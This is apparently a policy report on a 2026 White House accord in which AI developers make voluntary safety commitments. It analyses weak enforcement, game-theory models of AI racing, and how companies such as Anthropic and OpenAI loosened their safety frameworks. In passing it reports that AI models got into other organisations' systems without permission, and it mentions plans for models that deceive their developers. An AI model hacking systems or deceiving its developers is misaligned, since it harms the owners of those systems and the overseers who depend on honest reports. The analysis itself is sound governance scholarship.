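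Nobody faces a penalty for missing a deadline or failing an audit. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump's answer, recorded by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, was that the companies are "going to be policing each other". The four layers give them few means of doing so. Each company is checked internally, and its auditor reports to its own board, so rivals may never learn what the audit found.

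The administration has some informal leverage. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a "failure to take responsibility". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers. This was a change of emphasis, since Duball noticed that five days earlier Trump had left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

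### Is the Accord a lowest common denominator?

Every voluntary agreement is in one sense a lowest common denominator, because even its least willing signatory was willing to sign it. It is more useful to measure an agreement's depth by comparing each layer with what the strongest and weakest signatories were already doing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. This is truer of some layers than others.

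The requirement for internal controls adds little for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose published frameworks already cover every element on METR's list. It could require more of xAI and Nvidia, but only if "robust" means more than what they do now.

The clause on hacking is an exception because, read literally, it sets a standard well above the lowest common denominator. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI got into other organisations' systems without permission in 2026, so a company that could ensure this never happened would be ahead of today's leaders. However, the Accord does not penalise a company that falls short of the clause.

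The internal team that checks whether other people's controls work should make the most difference to xAI, which apparently had no meaningful safety team in July. The leading companies have had safety teams for years, but a checking team has a narrower job. These companies may also have something to add, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave even Anthropic less than half marks for how its policy assigns responsibility for risk.

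External audits could be the most demanding part of the Accord. An audit of a company's controls goes further than the outside testing of models in the 2023 White House commitments, because it covers what the staff do as well as what the model does. How much further depends on the contract each company signs with its auditor.

Most of the six will find the board committee easy to set up. OpenAI has had a board committee for safety since 2024. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia already have independent directors on their audit committees, as stock exchange rules require, and could give them the extra work. The committees will vary in how independent they are in practice. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he ultimately decides who sits on the board that oversees him.

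The Accord is therefore deeper in form than in content. All six companies have now promised a team, an auditor and a committee, and at least one of them seems to have lacked a team before. But the Accord does not specify how good any of these must be, so a company could comply at almost any level of quality. In this respect it is closer to the promise of "appropriate testing" than to the standard of 2.

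It is less clear that a reluctant company is to blame for this. Amodei had called for slower AI development before the meeting, and said afterwards that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing our progress". Anthropic and OpenAI might well have accepted a stricter text, perhaps one that addressed the speed of development, which none of the four layers covers.

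The government was also a party to the Accord, and it wanted very little regulation. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. This position probably made the government one of the least demanding parties. It also removed the threat of a federal law, which might have persuaded a reluctant company to accept stricter terms.

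### Critics and supporters

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This criticism fits the text most closely, and the plan for six separate internal standards, which came two months later, supports it.

Someone can hold this view and still want companies involved. The Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank Wheeler wrote for, had published a more welcoming piece about an earlier proposal, in which AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared framework for setting standards. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, as long as government and civil society took part in the process and the results were enforceable. Under the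 Accord, the government is a host and signatory but does not judge the standards.

Others doubt that self-regulation can work at all while the race continues. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and warned that hacking incidents would become more serious as models improve. Even much tighter wording in the Accord would not answer these objections.

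Supporters mostly defend the Accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting that "this is a start." Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks the Accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, and points out that companies also innovate in safety.

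The best argument for a flexible text is that detailed rules age quickly. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had helped make the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. This is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a document that has to last. But it does not explain why the Accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, or why it lets the company being audited decide the scope of the audit, because rules on those points would not go out of date when models improve.

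Trump gave a different defence, saying the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into them. He is partly right, since developers know their own systems far better than any official does. But the Accord itself calls for an external auditor, which makes sense only if outsiders can learn enough to judge.

Whether the Accord is a start depends on what the signatories do next. The text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which is much weaker than the agreement to keep negotiating that came with the ozone convention. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. However, the companies signed a text without dates in September and had accepted five deadlines by early December. That is quick for such pledges and is the best evidence so far for the supporters' view.

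The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) falls between the two camps, arguing that the Accord can succeed if either binding enforcement or federal oversight backs up the voluntary commitments. Binding enforcement does not exist yet, but federal oversight has begun in a small way. The task force has met the companies, agreed dates with them and told them to report incidents.

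The task force could do more by asking for all six sets of minimum standards in February and objecting publicly to the weak ones. A company in P's position would then have a reason to accept more than a 2. But it could still refuse, and the others could hold it to a 5 only through enforcement.

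## How competition lowers standards that every company would prefer to keep

Even if the companies agreed on a 5, each would have to keep its promise while a rival might gain by breaking its own. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how a standard can fail even though every company would prefer to keep it. In the simplest case, two developers, X and Y, each choose between testing a new model carefully and cutting corners to release it sooner. The first number in each cell is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

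| | Y is careful | Y cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| X is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| X cuts corners | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer Y is careful, developer X gets 3 points by being careful too and 4 by cutting corners. If Y cuts corners, X gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. X does better by cutting corners in both cases, and so does Y. They both cut corners and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful doesn't help, because each developer would still gain a point by breaking it.

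Now suppose that cutting corners alone pays only 2.5, perhaps because some customers would leave for the careful rival.

| | Y is careful | Y cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| X is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| X cuts corners | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

X now does best by doing whatever Y does. The situation is stable when both developers are careful, because neither would gain by cutting corners alone, but it is also stable when both cut corners. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

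The outcome depends on how much each developer trusts the other to be careful, and Askell and colleagues give the condition. If X thinks Y will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to X on average and cutting corners is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so being careful is worth more only when p is above two-thirds. A developer that was 60% sure its rival would be careful would still cut corners, even though both would prefer that they both be careful. In the first table, cutting corners is always worth one point more, so no amount of trust is enough.

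People usually compare AI development to the first game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes this comparison in its report on a petition with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories acknowledged that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But being careful alone is the worst outcome in both tables, so the petition fits either game. Which game applies depends on what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals would be careful.

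*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives on this problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, they were describing a game in which each company would hold back if it knew the others would too. By September, AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But such statements are easy to make, and a large company may also want rules because they would burden smaller competitors.

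### Moving developers from the first game to the second

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a higher payoff when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that cuts corners alone, and a lower payoff when everyone cuts corners. In the second table, changing any one of the four payoffs by half a point in the direction listed lowers the trust X needs from two-thirds to one-half.

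In the first table, mutual care becomes stable only once each developer gains more from it than from cutting corners while its rival is careful. That requires raising the 3 for mutual care or lowering the 4 for cutting corners alone. Compensating a developer that was careful alone would reduce its loss, but its rival would still want to cut corners.

A fine can do more than move developers into the second game. It can remove their need to trust each other. If a regulator charges 1.5 to any developer that cuts corners, the 4 in the first table becomes 2.5 and the 2 becomes 0.5, so being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. Liability for accidents works in a similar way. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make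 them pay for much of the harm they cause.

Repetition can help maintain standards without any outside body. Developers release many models, so if X cuts corners, Y can respond by cutting corners from then on. X would gain one point in the first round and lose one point in each later round, so it should be careful if it expects more than one further round and Y can see what it did. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress becomes very rapid, the race may look more like a single round, with little time for retaliation.

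Developers can also change the payoffs. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to rush at the end of the race, because OpenAI would no longer be competing with it.

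### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team chooses how much safety to give up.

Each team has a random capability score between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

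A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Each team gives up safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater chance of disaster. How much they give up depends on what the teams know about one another. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a maximum capability of 1.5 and an enmity of 1.

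| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

More teams raise the risk because a team's low safety level harms it only if it wins. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, a team wins half the time when there are two equal teams and a fifth of the time when there are five. A low safety level is therefore less likely to harm a team when there are five, but a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by just as much as it does with two.

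Information raises the risk because teams can use it to decide when to take chances. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which gives a 90% chance of disaster.

As an exception, adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

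Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Halving it in the two-team example cuts the risk from 25% to zero when teams know nothing, and from 52% to 30% when they know everything. This supports joint projects and shared research, though the enmity between two real companies is hard to estimate.

The teams choose only once, so none of them can reward a rival for holding back or punish it for speeding up. The result about information is therefore a poor argument for secrecy between companies that compete repeatedly.

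### Compute, a prize and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each lab chooses one share for capability research and keeps it for the whole period. Each lab's total computing power doubles every six months.

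Labs want to finish early because they value money more the sooner it comes, and because an early finish improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half the industry's total value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

Slowing down lowers the risk of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, because it gives safety research more time before models reach their most dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys them all, but each lab controls only its own speed. A lab that slows down alone gets a third of the safety it would get if all three slowed down.

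Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk, summed over every month of the period, before a lab will accept the delay. A reduction of 0.25% is enough under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff. A racing lab requires 8.3%, of which 0.25 points come from its impatience for money, 0.5 from the danger it can't control, and the other 7.5 from the prize.

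| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

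The common rule is far more drastic than "69 months" suggests, because capability research would almost stop at first. It would progress only because compute keeps growing. After 69 months of doubling every six months, a lab has about 2,900 times its original compute, and 0.06% of that is more than all the compute it had at the start. A one-year delay would be easier to imagine as policy, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

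If only one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

The Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, but its audits might lead labs to spend more on safety. If every lab had to put 25% of its compute into safety, which the Accord does not require, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. That is slightly lower than if one lab nearly stopped its research, so an agreement can reduce the danger without slowing the race.

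In this last calculation, the lab uses 25% of its compute for safety and 75% for research, which leaves none for customers. The model doesn't count income from customers during the takeoff period towards a lab's payoff. Real developers need that income to pay for more compute, so the model probably exaggerates how far they would go to offset a safety requirement.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

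The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the labs in the model chose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for speed would have to be for labs to race this fast, and how much slower they would go under a common rule, but it doesn't show that they would race this fast.

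The common rule helps less when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the improvement shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The prize also explains less of the gap, with its average share falling from 65% to 44%. These figures are averages of two estimates because the prize's share depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the shared-danger problem first.

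If the chance of disaster is below about 12%, labs would choose more than 50% research with or without a reward for speed, because the danger is too small to deter them. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, below this limit. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than such estimates because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

The model also fails to match the speed Gan assumed if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. With the reward for speed held at its usual strength, labs in a nine- or twelve-month takeoff still race and put 95% of their compute into research.

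Another assumption is that time spent on safety research makes later models less dangerous. If it did not, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

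### Models in which rivals can respond

Labs in Gan's model cannot change speed when a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

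The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to develop AI faster than it can be made safe. If the danger is low, only racing can last, because each firm would gain by abandoning a shared safe pace. If the danger is high, constant racing cannot last, because a firm would gain by briefly slowing to a safe pace even if its rival never slowed down. Between these extremes, either racing or a shared safe pace can last, as in the Stag Hunt. This middle range widens as each firm loses more from its rival's progress.

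In one of their examples from that middle range, the leader slows to a safe pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe and earn more than they would by racing. If the rival keeps racing whatever happens, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down. Even that small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

The two papers therefore disagree about whether voluntary pledges can hold. In Gan's model, a pledge to slow down collapses because each lab gains by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it can hold without a government, as long as each firm can see the other break it and start racing in response. Hidden progress weakens that threat, because a firm that uses powerful models internally for months before releasing them can build a large lead before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, a shared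 pace lasts only if rivals notice each other's progress soon enough.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In the newer model it makes restraint easier, because firms can act on what they learn about each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency can either encourage or discourage stopping. A firm that could detect a rival's stop quickly might wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops early. Still faster detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to respond quickly. But if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster.

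In Gan's model the safety share is fixed, so adding labs makes each lab shift compute from customers to research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that more competition shifts resources from safety to speed. It also finds that above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning. Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines why the United States and China similarly speed up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in a global catastrophe.

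Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about the effect of a single careful company. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a company that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can be better off. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value. If it is worth less, they speed up.

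Rivals also have to find a company's commitment convincing. If the company can revise it whenever a rival pulls ahead, that rival has little reason to slow down. Developers have already revised some of their commitments.

### How people behave in an experimental race

These models all assume that companies calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead watched pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. An unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

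The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Further analysis of 338 players showed that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead.

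This looks like a small-scale race to the bottom, but the evidence is limited. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Players risked only their own setback, whereas a careless AI developer can harm everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that a rival's behaviour can matter more to people than the size of the danger.

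### Safety can sell products

If customers prefer safer models, competition should push standards up. In the second payoff table, losing a few customers was enough to make mutual care stable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports part of this argument. It models a company that provides an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot and lose money when it gives customers bad legal advice.

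The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits, because an agency that makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from the others. The company that built the model may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. Competition among an AI developer's customers can therefore raise safety without giving the developer enough reason to invest.

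Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Customers notice bad advice and can switch to another product. They are less likely to notice that a developer skipped testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. Competition could therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while weakening precautions they don't see.

### An accident would harm every company

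Another objection is that companies won't race towards something that would ruin them all. To test this, suppose that each developer that cuts corners in the first payoff table might cause an accident, which would lower both developers' payoffs by 0.75 on average.

| | Y is careful | Y cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| X is careful | 3, 3 | 0.25, 3.25 |
| X cuts corners | 3.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

X still does better by cutting corners in both columns. X can't change the risk that Y causes an accident, so only the accident X itself might cause affects its choice. The expected loss to X from that accident is 0.75, which is less than the one point X gains by cutting corners. Both developers end up with 0.5 instead of 2, so the shared danger makes the race much more harmful without stopping it. If the expected loss were above 1, both would be careful.

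The objection therefore holds when the danger is large enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how large for two sides that can either build an extremely powerful AI or hold back. Suppose that winning is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and building the AI causes a catastrophe with probability p. If the other side holds back, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD on average, while holding back is worth zero. Holding back is better when p is above W ÷ (W + D), and the race is then a Stag Hunt. That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

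A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to treat a catastrophe as nine times as bad as winning is good. Its executives and staff might, since they would suffer from the catastrophe too, and several have publicly put the probability of one at 10% or more. Even if they do, rival companies could still race, because in a Stag Hunt each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

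### Leaders may have room to be careful

The idea that AI companies are in a race assumes that a company loses a lot from a small delay. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be wrong, because companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They say their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

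Even on Gan's assumptions, a lab could survive a one-month delay. If it fell a month behind two rivals it had been level with, its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 32%. It would lose roughly 2.75% of its expected value, which is a lot of money for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI halted a rollout over safety concerns the day before the Accord, which shows that a leading developer sometimes accepts such a delay.

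How much safety work a leading developer can do without losing its lead depends on how close its nearest rival is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows its rivals' capabilities can take full safety precautions without losing the race if its lead is large enough, but almost none if the race is close. So a US developer that is five months ahead of the best open-weight models still has little time for extra testing if another US developer is only two weeks behind.

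## How companies have changed their own safety rules

If competition lowers safety standards, companies are likely to loosen their most burdensome rules while rivals are close behind. The published frameworks partly support this prediction. Several developers have weakened their most burdensome promise, to stop work on a model until they could make it safe enough. But they also added rules over the same years, often in the same revision.

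| Date | Company | What it loosened | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the rules may depend on rivals | Plans for models that deceive their developers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No longer tracks persuasion; may relax safeguards if a rival does | Separate reports on safeguards |
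| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| August 2025 | xAI | Nothing | First full framework, with a numerical limit on lying |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Nothing major | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The promise to pause | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer staff see the complete risk reports | Must disclose every redaction |

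Anthropic accounts for half the table, partly because it publishes a changelog explaining its revisions. This makes its retreats easier to find than those of a company that simply replaces the old document.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on the danger of AI manipulating people. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking large-scale persuasion under its safety framework and left it to its ordinary usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its own framework tracks. The two companies compete for the same customers, so competition alone doesn't explain the difference well. They probably disagreed about how serious the danger was.

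Companies' promises to stop development show a clearer trend towards weaker commitments. In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold" further work or take other precautions. By February 2025 it had added that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted something similar. Meta promised in its first framework, also from February 2025, to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk. The Future of Life Institute has since counted Meta among the companies that weakened or dropped such a pledge.

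### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains the best-known clause of this kind. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for those capabilities. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

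Anthropic had earlier included a similar provision in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. It could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

| Framework | What triggers the clause | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
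| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar rules | Google's internal governance bodies | Nothing specific to this clause |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic argues that its own models add little to it | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; also the board and a trust if the argument plays a major role | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it did to warn the public |

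Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect without a separate clause. Its threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so it would become harder to cross once a rival's model made the same attack possible.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the rival would protect against a race to the bottom if companies could measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose companies M and N both have this clause and both start with safeguards worth 8 out of 10. Each sees only what the other publishes, so it underrates the other by one point, at 7. Each may then drop to 7.5, half a point above its estimate of the other.

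Two hypothetical companies, M and N, both start with safeguards at level 8, but each underestimates the other's by one point. M rates N's safeguards at 7 and lowers its own to 7.5. N then rates M's at 6.5 and lowers its own to 7. M now rates N's at 6 and lowers its own to 6.5. After ten such moves, N is at 3, and at every step the company that moved believed it was still the safer of the two. If both had measured correctly, neither could have lowered its safeguards, because staying ahead would have required a level above 8.

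The condition about overall risk can also fail. Suppose criminals need only one badly guarded model to plan an attack. Once company N's model is badly guarded, company M adds little danger by relaxing its own safeguards, and the reverse is also true. Each company can then correctly claim, indefinitely, that its own weak safeguards add little danger, even though the danger would fall if both tightened their safeguards together. Rigorous confirmation makes this cycle less likely to start, but OpenAI itself decides whether its confirmation is rigorous.

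Anthropic's current policy also has commitments that work in the opposite direction. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay a model to do so.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

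Version 3.0, in February 2026, ended that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely, as they do in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in early December. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as those it activated in 2025, and advice to policymakers on early detection. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require the second-highest of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

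Parts of the pause survive, but only for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. This second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that argument. The first applies only when Anthropic is well ahead of the field and, judging by race models, has the least to lose by being cautious.

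Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

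Two other reasons have less to do with rivals. First, Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, no company could meet the highest security standard, which RAND considered "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

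*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on how the first two problems combine. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. When a test is ambiguous and one answer would halt the company's business, the people interpreting it have a strong reason to prefer the other answer. Dropping the pause removes that incentive, but giving the decision to outside testers would also reduce it while keeping the promise in place.

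Critics mostly reply that the company should have kept its promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that people mistook a revisable policy for "binding ourselves to the mast". Both views can be right, because a company can keep to the letter of a policy that it may rewrite at any time and still disappoint people who relied on it, particularly if their understanding of the policy had helped the company gain staff and goodwill.

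A second criticism concerns how Anthropic complied with California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its main policy. The detailed promises in the main policy therefore stayed voluntary, and the legally binding document contained few. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included both this and the loss of the pause commitment in a list of complaints in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility and responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety.

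The revision is the best evidence so far that competition erodes promises, because Anthropic named competition as a cause. Anthropic had an interest in blaming its rivals, but the content of the change supports its account. Ambiguous tests alone would have been a reason to change the tests or hand them to outsiders, but they don't explain why a promise should depend on whether competitors make the same one. Anthropic also gave up the pause before it had to use it. In July 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

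### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Several developers have released a major model before its safety report, or without one.

| Model | Released | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card on 16 April 2025 |
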